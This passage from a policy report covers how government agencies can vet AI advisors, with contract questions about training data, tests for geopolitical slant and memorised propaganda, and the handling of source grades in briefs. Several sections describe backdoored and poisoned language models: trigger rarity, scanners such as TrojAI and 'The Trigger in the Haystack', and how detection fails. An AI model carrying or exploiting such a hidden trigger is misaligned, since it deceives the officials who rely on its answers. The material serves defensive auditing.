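Much of the best evidence on contaminated training text comes from public data. Waight and colleagues could count state-scripted articles because the dataset was public, whereas DFRLab could only probe what a Llama model had memorised. But making data public doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked it for a particular problem, and attackers can study the data too.

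Suppose the closed model answers 950 of an agency's 1,000 test questions correctly and the open one answers 880. Seventy more errors per 1,000 questions would be a lot to accept for protection against a kind of poisoning that nobody has publicly confirmed in a government advisor. The agency could use the closed model for daily work and put its most sensitive questions to both. If their answers about a border dispute differ, staff can search the open model's training text for the likely source of its answer. Matching answers are weaker evidence that both are right, because the models were trained on much of the same web text.

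### Questions for the contract

An agency has the most influence over a supplier before it signs the contract. In his memorandum, Vought told agencies to make their disclosure requirements material to eligibility and payment, so that they can end the contract if a supplier refuses to correct a problem. Agencies exempt from the memorandum can use the same term. If the seller is not the developer, the contract should require answers from the developer.

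| Question | Evidence that would count as an answer |
|---|---|
| Which exact model are we buying? | A hash of the weights, which staff compare with the installed copy |
| When does the text for each stage of training end? | A date for every dataset, including post-training data and later updates |
| Which datasets did you use? | A signed bill of materials with versions and hashes |
| Which sites supplied the most text in the languages we work in? | The largest 1,000 domains for each language, with page counts |
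| How much text came from the sites on our list? | Page counts for each site before and after filtering, from a search that agency staff watched |
| What do your filters remove? | The written rules, or results for test pages that the agency supplies |
| Can our cleared staff search the training text? | A working index on the agency's network for the life of the contract |
| Who wrote the post-training examples? | A list of contractors, their countries and any models that generated text |
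| Did you change the model to satisfy another government? | A description of each change, with answers from before and after it |
| How will you tell us about suspected poisoning? | A named contact, a deadline in days and a record of past incidents |
| Can we test the model independently? | Enough access and time to run tests that the supplier has not seen |
| What do you not know about the data? | A written list of gaps, signed by the person responsible for the data |

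Draft legislation in the U.S. Congress lists poisoning and compromises of a developer's data supply chain as AI incidents, so suppliers may eventually have a legal definition to use when reporting them. Until then, the contract should define "incident" and include suspected cases, because a supplier that waits for proof may never report anything.

Test pages let a supplier show what its filters do without revealing how they work. Suppose the agency prepares 800 pages: 200 copies of known false stories, 200 reworded versions, 200 ordinary articles with a planted comment underneath, and 200 genuine pages in a neighbouring country's language. The supplier first records a hash of its filtering software, so that it can't adjust the filters unnoticed after seeing the pages, and then runs the filters on the pages while agency staff watch.

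If the filters remove 190 of the copies but only 70 of the reworded versions, they probably detect particular wording and would miss propaganda that someone had taken the time to rephrase. If the filters keep only 40 of the 200 genuine pages, they are discarding most of the honest text about that country, and the model will learn about it only from the few publishers that remain.

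## Testing an isolated model and limiting what it absorbed

If a supplier can't or won't answer questions about its training data, the agency can examine only the model itself. An isolated model is easier to test in one respect, because its weights stay fixed and staff can repeat a test months later and compare the results. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* warns that anyone who repeats its audits of public chatbots after a few weeks will probably get different answers.

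The following tests need no training data, and staff should run them before officials start using the model and again whenever the supplier replaces it. In May 2025, Claude gave false information in only 3 of 45 responses to prompts about Russian false claims, but NewsGuard found that it did worse in 2026.

| Test | A bad result | What a clean result fails to show |
|---|---|---|
| Matched questions about rival states, in several languages | The judgement changes when the countries swap roles or the question changes language | That the model is even-handed about other incidents or in other languages |
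| Known false stories in neutral, leading and hostile wording | The model confirms stories from before its cut-off date more often than later ones | That it would reject a false story nobody has catalogued |
| The same question with and without documents | The model repeats its old answer although a document contradicts it | That it chooses well between documents that disagree |
| The opening words of known propaganda | The model continues the text almost word for word | That it learned nothing from articles it can't recite |
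| A scan for backdoors | A short phrase sharply changes the answers to unrelated questions | That the model has no backdoor of another kind |

### Matched questions about rival states

Matched questions describe the same event with the countries exchanged. Bladon and Bent (2026) wrote 79 such scenarios for *It's the Humans, Not the Data*. In one, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace, the other country shoots it down, and the two governments disagree about whether the incursion was deliberate. The researchers filled in 28 pairs of countries and asked which country had acted more justifiably, then which had acted less justifiably. A model that favours one country should change its answer between these questions. Only 31 scenarios produced that change reliably enough for the main analysis, so an agency should expect to discard many of the scenarios it writes.

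Suppose staff write 100 usable border incidents. The model blames the neighbouring state in 80 of them when that state is the intruder, but blames its rival in only 55 when the roles are reversed. A five-point gap could easily be chance, but this 25-point gap is very unlikely to be. It still doesn't prove that anyone manipulated the model, which may be drawing on the neighbour's real record of incursions. Staff can repeat the incidents with invented countries to see how the model judges them without such a record.

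Bladon and Bent compared seven base models with their finished versions and concluded that geopolitical bias comes from post-training. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, for example, was close to neutral on China before post-training but afterwards favoured China at average odds of about 18 to 1. Waight and colleagues, however, changed a model's answers by adding state-scripted articles to its pretraining. The two results are compatible, because Bladon and Bent's forced choices between countries may not reveal a favourable tone in longer answers, and they accept that their base models may have biases the questions didn't bring out. An agency should therefore test the finished model even if it has already tested the base version.

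It also shouldn't rely on the developer's nationality. Post-training moved six of the seven models in the direction Bladon and Bent associated with the developer's country or region, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in eight. *PowerBench* (2026) tested 24 models on requests that would shift power between countries and found no sign that the models' bias between the US and China depended on where the developer was based.

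A model's answers also depend on the language of the question. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, gave three current models ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war in Ukraine, in 112 languages. Subtracting average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from average agreement with the pro-Russian ones gives a balance between −100 and 100. It was −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian and −43 in Mandarin. The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but an official asking in Russian would get answers that leaned noticeably less that way than one asking in Ukrainian.

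Chupilkin suggests that propaganda in the training text may be responsible but doesn't trace the cause. The balance closest to zero, −27, was in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. A model that understands a language poorly may also give answers nearer the middle, so staff should include some neutral factual questions in each language to check how well the model understands it.

Whether a model passes can depend on the marking scheme. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), by a member of Taiwan's parliament, found that 15 of 17 models answered questions about Taiwan's sovereignty differently in Chinese and English. GPT-5.2 was one of the two with perfect scores in both languages, but Beijing would mark the same answers very differently. An agency can avoid some of this dispute by measuring how much answers change between languages and letting its analysts judge which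 answer is right.

Staff should also ask for answers in the form that officials will use. In Chupilkin's *Geopolitical alignment* (2026), four models scored identical policies described as supported by different governments. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini gave much lower scores when the supporter was China or Russia. DeepSeek mostly didn't until it was also asked to justify its score. An agency that asked DeepSeek only for numerical ratings would have missed this.

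### False stories and memorised text

Staff can use false stories that first appeared after an isolated model's training ended as a control, because the model cannot have absorbed them. Suppose they ask leading questions, such as "Why did the general sell the missiles?", about 40 false stories from before the cut-off date and 40 from after it. If the model confirms 14 of the older stories and 13 of the newer ones, it is mostly agreeing with the questioner. If it confirms 14 of the older stories but only 3 of the newer ones, it has probably absorbed some of the older ones. Another 40 questions about true but obscure events would expose a model that gets a good score by denying everything.

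Responses to NewsGuard's hostile prompts, which ask for misinformation outright, need a separate score. An analyst may have a good reason to ask what an enemy broadcaster would say about an incident, and a model that writes a convincing script doesn't necessarily treat it as true. It is more worrying if the model makes the same claim in reply to a neutral question.

Good results from public chatbots don't show that an isolated model would do as well. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test, run with NewsGuard, in which chatbots did surprisingly well on 30 questions based on recent Chinese, Iranian and Russian false narratives. Those chatbots can often look up a correction on the web, which an isolated model can't do.

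To look for memorised propaganda, staff can repeat DFRLab's test, which gave a base model the first sentence of an article. Finished assistants often don't continue an article, but shorter phrases can work. Waight and colleagues chose 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state-coordinated media and gave commercial models the first ten words. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web. The agency should include phrases published after the cut-off date, because a model can sometimes predict the end of a slogan that wasn't in its training data.

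### With and without documents

*That's Deprecated!* (2025), a study of programming questions, describes a procedure that also suits an AI advisor. Staff ask a question without documents and record the answer. They then repeat the question with a document that contradicts that answer, and note whether the new answer follows the model's memory, the document or neither.

Suppose staff choose 100 government posts for which the model, when asked without documents, names someone who has since left. They then give it a current document for each post. If the model now gives 86 new names, 9 old ones and 5 that are neither, it has answered from memory in 9% of cases. At that rate, officials who ask 200 such questions a week would get 18 outdated answers even though the model had the right documents.

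Staff should also run the test in reverse, using 100 forged documents that each contradict a fact the model already knows. A model that follows every document will also follow the forgeries. In both tests, the best answer is to report what the document says and point out that it conflicts with the model's earlier information.

### Why random questions rarely meet a trigger

If a backdoor's trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, 10,000 random prompts have about a 1% chance of including it (1 − 0.999999^10,000). For a 95% chance, staff would need about 3 million prompts, which would take one machine almost six months at five seconds each. If the model acts on the trigger only 8% of the time, they would need about 37 million prompts for the same chance of seeing the behaviour. Somebody would still have to recognise it.

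The chance that a question contains the trigger may also be far lower than one in a million. If the trigger is a particular sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are a million billion possible sequences. Planned questions work much better when the agency can list the possible triggers. If the trigger is the name of one of 5,000 foreign officials, the agency is certain to include it by asking for a summary about each official.

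*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested feeding a model's answers back to it as new prompts. Across six models, this triggered a backdoor in 2.16% of attempts, compared with 0.83% for repeating the same prompt. It also produced false alarms in 0.17% of attempts on clean models. The method needs no access to the weights, which helps if the supplier won't share them. But a backdoor that appears once in 50 or 100 attempts is much easier to trigger than the one in the calculation above.

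### Backdoor scanners

Scanners look for traces that a backdoor leaves inside the model. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, studied the problem in a programme called TrojAI. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe two main approaches in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights and is fast, but it performs much worse on large, complex models. Trigger inversion works backwards to find the input that sets off the backdoor. It takes far more computing power but was arguably the more successful approach. Reese and colleagues call language models an unsolved "security crisis" because there are too many possible inputs to search.

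Less than two weeks after that report, researchers at Microsoft published a way to shrink the search. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that poisoned models tend to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, with no question after it, and collect 510 outputs under different settings. A poisoned model often reproduces some of the planted examples.
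2. Extract the pieces of text that recur most often.
3. Put short sequences from those pieces in front of harmless questions. Look for sequences that the model processes almost separately from the question, and that make its answers less varied and very different from normal.
4. Test the ten best candidates on more questions, and flag the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of a trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour. Other detectors require different things from the agency.

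| Method | What staff need | Backdoors detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner | The model's files | 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted reply (88%) | 0 of 13 clean models |
| BAIT, an earlier scanner, as Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it | The model's files | 43% to 92%, depending on the model; unfinished after 24 hours on another | Not given in the comparison |
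| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) | The weights, plus clean models for comparison | Every backdoored model in a run of 50 suspects | 0 of 6 clean models after a correction; 2 of 6 before it |

The false-alarm rates come from very few clean models. When a scan raises no false alarms on 13 clean models, the true rate could still be as high as about 21%, and with only 6 models it could be as high as 39%. The two false alarms in the last row came from clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which is how strongly each training step changes the weights. A supplier's ordinary training choices can therefore look like sabotage. Reese and colleagues also found that models develop accidental triggers by learning misleading shortcuts, so a positive scan is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove an attack.

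Suppose an agency thinks there is a 1% chance that its model has a backdoor. If the scanner detects 88% of backdoors and gives no false alarms, a clean scan lowers that chance to 0.12%. If half of the plausible backdoors are of kinds the scanner can't detect, and it detects 88% of the rest, a clean scan lowers the chance only to 0.56%.

The second figure is probably closer to an agency's real position. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted their backdoors by further training finished models, the largest with 14 billion weights. They did not test poisoning during pretraining, which is the main concern with text from the open web. Their scanner found five of six backdoors that made models write insecure code, but Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same reply. A backdoor that left one general out of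 every summary would produce a different reply each time.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) propose a method that doesn't depend on memorised examples. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal calculations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the ordinary behaviour but not the hidden one, because the prompts don't contain the trigger. Staff then give both models 518 groups of test prompts and examine the groups where the models differ most.

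One test model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. General prompts about Harry Potter stood out strongly even though they did not set off the backdoor, so an auditor would have known where to look. All eight backdoored models differed sharply from their copies when the researchers supplied the real trigger, but an agency won't have the trigger. Related prompts give little help when the trigger is a meaningless string. A person also has to judge the ranking, because even a clean model will always have about 26 groups in the top 5%.

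The method gave only a weak signal for censorship of Chinese political topics, so it can't replace the matched questions. Haselhorst and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 9 billion weights and warn that finding nothing doesn't prove nothing is there. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known backdoor action and tried to work out what triggers it, looking for meaningful conditions such as the year being 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

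### Filtering, further training and editing

| Remedy | Whether an agency can apply it itself |
|---|---|
| Filtering text before training | Only to text it adds in its own updates; otherwise it has to choose a developer who filters |
| Further training | Yes, if it holds the weights and the licence allows it |
| Editing the model's internal calculations | With the weights and a research team, but not yet as a routine repair |
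| Requiring answers to rest on supplied documents | Yes, with almost any model |

*TildeOpen LLM* describes how the Latvian company Tilde filtered the training text for its model of 34 European languages. Tilde first excluded blacklisted websites, including propaganda sites banned in the EU, but still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text. It then sorted that text into 200 topics by vocabulary and removed every topic whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which amounted to about 5% of the Russian documents.

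Topic filtering catches copies of propaganda on sites that aren't on any blacklist, but it also discards honest Russian-language reporting about the war. The developers' five standard benchmarks covered grammar, reading comprehension and general knowledge, so they don't show whether the filtering made the model less likely to repeat propaganda. An agency considering the model should run the false-story test on it.

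Further training can suppress some backdoors. In tests of *BackFlush* (2026), one version of the treatment cut the success rate of attacks from 95–99% to 1–4% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Another version cut the rate to below 1% without that damage. Other backdoors have survived further training, and Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier research in which training against attacks made the backdoors harder to detect. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, so the agency should repeat the whole test plan on a treated model.

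Training a model for a friendly country's language may not make it resist disinformation from that country's enemies. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) found that when the adapted models it tested were questioned in Russian, the Ukrainian-oriented one resisted Russian disinformation least and the Russian-oriented one resisted it most. The training text, languages covered and question format mattered more than a model's nominal origin. An agency that retrains a model to correct a slant also has to decide what counts as neutral, and it could easily end up training its advisor to agree with current policy.

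Researchers can sometimes correct a false belief by changing a model's internal calculations as it runs. Churina and colleagues took models they had trained on false facts and replaced the numbers at one stage of the calculation with those from a clean copy. This restored the right preference in up to 56.8% of cases. The method requires a clean copy, which an agency could use instead of the altered model.

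Finding the trace of a backdoor is also easier than disabling the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch, while removing certain others could suppress the switch. The researchers knew the trigger and could compare prompts with and without it, which an agency usually can't. Editing the parts of a model that favour memory over documents looks no more dependable. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites research in which these parts switched roles after a slight change in how strongly memory and documents conflicted.

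### Making answers rest on documents

An agency can tell almost any model to answer only from the passages it receives and to say when they don't contain the answer, but the model won't always follow this instruction. In *Task Matters* (2025), every model did worse on questions it was supposed to answer from a document when the document contradicted what it had learned. Models told to rely on their own knowledge were also influenced by a document they should have ignored. How often a model answers from memory instead of the passages depends on the task and the document, so the agency needs a rate measured on its own questions, like the 9% in the example about government posts.

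Models were more likely to keep to what they had learned when the document seemed implausible. That protects against crude forgeries, but a skilled forger can make a false report plausible, and an advisor could disregard a true report of an unexpected event. Staff should therefore include surprising but true events in the document test. If the model accepts 95 of 100 routine updates but only 70 of 100 reports of sudden resignations, broken alliances and surprise attacks, analysts should read reports of such events themselves.

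Documents also don't remove a slant in how the model interprets them. Staff can measure the remaining slant by repeating the matched border incidents with a short evidence file for each, identical except that the countries are swapped. If the gap in blame falls from 25 points to 8, the documents have removed about two thirds of the slant on those incidents. If it stays at 25, better documents won't solve the problem, and the agency should try another model or leave judgements of blame to its analysts.

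## Showing decision-makers where a claim came from

A minister may never see an AI advisor's answer, even if it follows its documents closely. The minister is more likely to read a brief that an aide wrote from a summary of the answer, and each rewriting can drop the grade that staff gave the original report.

### How a doubtful report becomes a fact

Suppose a lorry driver tells the embassy on 5 March that a bridging unit, which carries temporary bridges for an army, may move to the river by 12 March. The driver heard this from a cousin in the army. Six of the driver's ten earlier reports proved true, and nobody else has reported the move, so staff grade the report C3 (fairly reliable source, possibly true).

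| Stage | Wording |
|---|---|
| The embassy's cable | A lorry driver heard from a cousin in the army that a bridging unit may move to the river by 12 March. No other reporting. C3. |
| The advisor's summary | A source reports that a bridging unit may move to the river by 12 March. |
| An analyst's daily summary of 30 such items | A bridging unit will reach the river by 12 March. |
| The minister's brief | The neighbour is moving bridging equipment to the river to prepare for a crossing. |

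Nobody in this chain meant to mislead the minister, but the advisor left out the grade and any reference to the cousin, the analyst changed "may" to "will", and the aide who wrote the brief added a motive that no source had mentioned.

Qualifications are easy to cut because a sentence still makes sense without them. If each rewrite has an 80% chance of keeping a qualification, the qualification has a 51% chance of surviving three rewrites. Edmondson argues in *Judgment Under Tempo* that digital platforms that reward speed and legibility make restraint harder for analysts to sustain. Semafor reports that the CIA expects to have AI "co-workers" in all its analytic platforms within two years, so more of the rewriting will soon involve software.

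A brief that kept the doubt might read:

> There is a roughly even chance that the neighbour will move a bridging unit to the river by 12 March. Confidence is low because this judgement rests on one second-hand report from a fairly reliable source. Satellite images from 4 March show no bridging equipment near the river. No source has explained why the unit would move. Images due on 7 March should show whether the unit has left its depot.

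"Roughly even chance" stands for the analyst's estimate of 50%, which takes into account both the images and the driver's record. The code can go in an endnote for analysts, because Samet's captains disagreed widely about what the grades meant. The brief leaves out the driver's job and any mention of the cousin to protect both people.

The most useful safeguard is to write every summary from the original cable, never from an earlier summary, and to have software copy the cable's grade into each new summary.

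### Directives 203 and 206

Two directives set the American rules. One of them, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as Directive 203, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, and separate reported information from their own assumptions and judgements. They must also express likelihood with a fixed set of terms.

| Chance | Term | Permitted alternative |
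|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

Likelihood is how probable an event is, while confidence is how well the evidence and reasoning support that estimate. An analyst can have high confidence that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Directive 203 bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so the brief about the bridging unit states them in separate sentences.

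Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to add a numbered endnote whenever a judgement depends on a source. They should cite the most original source they can use, and they describe anything that affects the source's quality, such as its age, access or possible bias. For intelligence and diplomatic reports, they must take this description from the source document, and flag and explain any substantial change to it. Under that rule, an analyst could not have changed the driver's second-hand account to "a source reports" without flagging and explaining the change.

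The directive only "strongly encourages" a source summary statement, a short account of the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole. In an emergency, an agency may send out a report without full sourcing but must reissue it with the sources within 30 days.

Directive 206 applies to report types that the agencies have put on a central list, and it defines a disseminated product as one that the agency has reviewed or validated. If an official reads an answer straight from an AI advisor's screen, nobody has reviewed it, so the directive probably doesn't apply. An agency should write the same requirements into its own rules for its advisor.

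ODNI first issued its standard for open sources, numbered 206-01, in 2017 and substantially updated it in December 2024. Federal News Network reports that in the new version ODNI covers AI-generated text and asks agencies to minimise the sharing of unevaluated open-source data. According to Pangea Research, analysts must cite an AI tool in enough detail for a reader to judge what it contributed, because the same model can give different results with a different prompt or settings. When a commercial provider resells someone else's data, the citation should name the original owner and describe any changes the provider made.

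Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* quotes the standard's example of a source description for AI-generated text. The description names an invented platform and gives the prompt, which asks for a formal report on Beijing with citations from National Geographic. A reader learns how the text was produced but not whether the magazine supports its claims. For the bridging unit, an analyst should cite the cable as the source and the AI advisor only as the tool that summarised it.

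ODNI's later AI directive, Directive 505, refers questions of analytic bias back to Directive 203. In March 2026 the office was still developing a wider AI framework, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026).

Britain's inquiry into the Iraq war reached similar conclusions. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, by Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, reports that the inquiry recommended that analysts describe how robust their evidence is, state likelihoods explicitly and separate fact from opinion. It also warned them against letting "constant repetition of received wisdom" turn supposition into certainty. British assessments have their own scale of terms, in which "likely" means 55% to 75%, so a joint brief should print the percentages beside the words.

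### How often AI citations support the sentence

A citation can point to a source that does not exist, or to a real source that does not support the sentence. Software can prevent the first failure in a closed collection by rejecting any document identifier that isn't on the collection's list, but the second is harder to detect.

*DeepTRACE* (2025) defines citation accuracy as the share of an answer's citations whose source supports the sentence. It defines citation thoroughness as the number of correct citations divided by the number of cases where a source supports a sentence in the answer. In its example, four of an answer's seven citations are correct, and there are ten cases where a source supports a sentence. Accuracy is therefore 4 out of 7 (57%), and thoroughness is 4 out of 10 (40%).

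Neither measure counts a sentence that has no citation and no support, so an agency needs to count those separately. An advisor also scores higher on thoroughness by citing every copy of the same story, which can make circular reporting look like confirmation.

*DeepResearch Bench* (2025) tested AI research tools on 100 doctoral-level tasks. Citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with web search, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). If errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations would have a 0.7% chance of containing no bad ones at the lower rate and 29% at the higher. A long list of citations is a poor sign of accuracy, since Google's tool produced the most supported citations, about 111 per report, but was clearly less accurate than Perplexity's.

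*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* also describes DRACO, a test based on 100 tasks from real use of Perplexity. The best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. Both scores are marks against a scoring guide, so the 65% does not mean that 35% of the citations were wrong.

An aide who only checks that a link opens would miss errors in the claim it is meant to support. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) evaluated 14 models and found that they consistently linked to working, relevant pages, but the facts in their reports matched those pages less well. When the models searched more deeply, their factual accuracy fell, while the links looked as good as before.

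All these tests examined public research tools, and developers have since replaced the models used in the earliest test. An agency should measure its own advisor, and it should not treat an accurate citation as evidence that the claim is true. Guerra and colleagues planted pages containing false claims, and most of the chatbots' links to those pages would count as accurate citations.

### Whether readers check

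Citations protect a reader only if somebody opens them. In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) points to many examples of people trusting a generally reliable system's output even when they know it sometimes fails. Pfaff also relays the argument that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. If that is right, officials will check citations less as the advisor improves, and will be more likely to miss the errors that remain. But Pfaff's commentary doesn't measure how often officials open citations or notice labels.

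An agency can run a training exercise to test whether officials respond more to a source's grade when it appears as a code in the margin or in words within the sentence. Staff could give 60 officials a brief with ten claims, one of which contradicts its cited passage and another of which comes from a source graded E. Half the officials would see the grade as a code and half would see it in words, and staff would then ask everyone which claims they would act on. If 20 of the 30 who saw the words would hold back on the E-graded claim, compared with 8 of the 30 who saw the code, the agency should use words. The software can also record how many officials opened the passage that contradicts its claim.

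### From each claim to its passage

The advisor can build a link from each claim to its source in four steps:

1. Software gives every retrieved passage an identifier, and the model attaches one or more identifiers to each factual sentence.
2. Software rejects any identifier that the model did not receive, and checks that quoted words appear in the passage exactly.
3. A second model compares each sentence with its passage and flags possible mismatches for a person to check.
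4. The reader's screen opens the passage at the right place, with its date and a grade taken from the agency's database.

The link should lead to the version of the document the advisor used, as FINOS recommends in its guidance for financial firms. Otherwise a reader may open a corrected report and wonder where the claim came from. If the reader isn't cleared to see the passage, the screen can show a description of the source that they are cleared to see.

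The third step needs its own test, because a reader can easily mistake a cable containing "may move" for support for "will move". Staff can give the advisor 100 statements with qualifications like "may", have it summarize them, and then have it summarize that summary. If 90 qualifications remain in the first summary and 65 in the second, staff can estimate how often the advisor drops them.

Each brief also needs a source summary, because a list of links doesn't show how the sources are related. For the bridging unit, it might read: "Three reports mention the move, but two repeat the first. The agency has no images of the depot since 4 March and no source inside the unit." Software can identify shared origins from the documents' records, but an analyst should describe the gaps, because the advisor can only report on what the collection contains.

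### Permission to decline

The agency should allow its advisor to answer "not enough reliable evidence" about one claim or the whole question. The advisor should also explain what is missing, for example "one unconfirmed report and no recent images", so that a minister knows what to ask for next.

An advisor that declines to answer too often is also unhelpful. Directive 203 warns analysts against avoiding difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, describes a British review of 36 assessments from 1947 to 1951. The reviewers classed 25 as correct, three as incorrect and eight as not yet proved incorrect, and admitted that they had worded some judgements equivocally enough to leave themselves a wide margin of error.

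Staff can test whether an advisor relies on weak evidence or declines too often by asking it 100 questions that the collection answers well and 100 for which it holds only weak reports. An advisor that declines 4 of the first group and 85 of the second is probably cautious enough. If it declines 40 of the first group, officials will soon go back to a chatbot that always answers.

### Checking a sample of answers

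American agencies already grade samples of their finished reports. Riehle explains that ODNI picks reports at random each year, and two graders separately score them from 0 to 3 on each standard except accuracy, which is too hard to determine. The two then agree on a score, and a third grader reviews it. The Defense Intelligence Agency does something similar every six months, with graders from a different division than the one that wrote the report.

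Critics cited by Riehle warn that tired graders may look only for superficial signs that a report meets the standards. A grader of AI answers could easily tick a box because a citation is present, so graders should also enter on the form the words in the cited passage that support the claim. In two experiments, Marcoci and colleagues found that even basic training made graders more consistent and brought their scores closer to those of experts. The experiments did not test whether reports with high scores reach more accurate conclusions.

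Suppose an advisor gives 5,000 answers a week and reviewers check 100 at random, which takes about 17 hours at ten minutes each. If six of the 100 contain a citation that doesn't support its claim, the true rate across all 5,000 is probably between 2% and 13%. But if only ten of the 5,000 answers go into ministers' briefs, the random sample will include one of them only about once every five weeks, so reviewers should check all ten as well.

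### The cost, and leaders who will not read it

At three minutes per claim, checking a brief with 20 claims takes an hour, which is too long when ministers meet in 40 minutes. An analyst can instead take 15 minutes to check the five claims that the main judgement depends on, and mark the rest as unchecked. Even an urgent brief can include links to its sources, because the software adds them as it writes.

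Leaders have little time for a discussion of sources. A critic of Directive 203 complains in The Cipher Brief that it lists relevance to the decision-maker only fifth among its nine standards, and recalls the view that analysis with no obvious link to a decision is useless. Directive 206 leaves room for brevity by telling analysts to avoid exhaustive lists of sources.

Stating the doubt takes little space. The rewritten brief about the bridging unit is 58 words longer than the flat statement, which adds about 15 seconds of reading. If that is too much, the aide can write, "An unconfirmed, second-hand report suggests that a bridging unit may move to the river by 12 March." That is three words longer than the false version. The grade should be in the sentence the leader will read, and the endnotes and links are for the staff who prepare the leader's questions.

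Some leaders and managers will read the warning and disregard it. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an informant code-named Curve Ball was arguably the most important source for the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. Marcoci and colleagues recount that the only American intelligence official to have met him raised doubts with the CIA about his credibility. A senior official on the agency's Iraq task force replied that the war would happen whatever Curve Ball had said, and that those in power probably weren't interested in whether he knew what he was talking about.

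A better label would not have changed that official's mind. An agency can make such a warning harder to omit unnoticed by having software compare the final brief with its sources' grades and list every removed qualification. A named officer then has to restore each one or record a reason for leaving it out.
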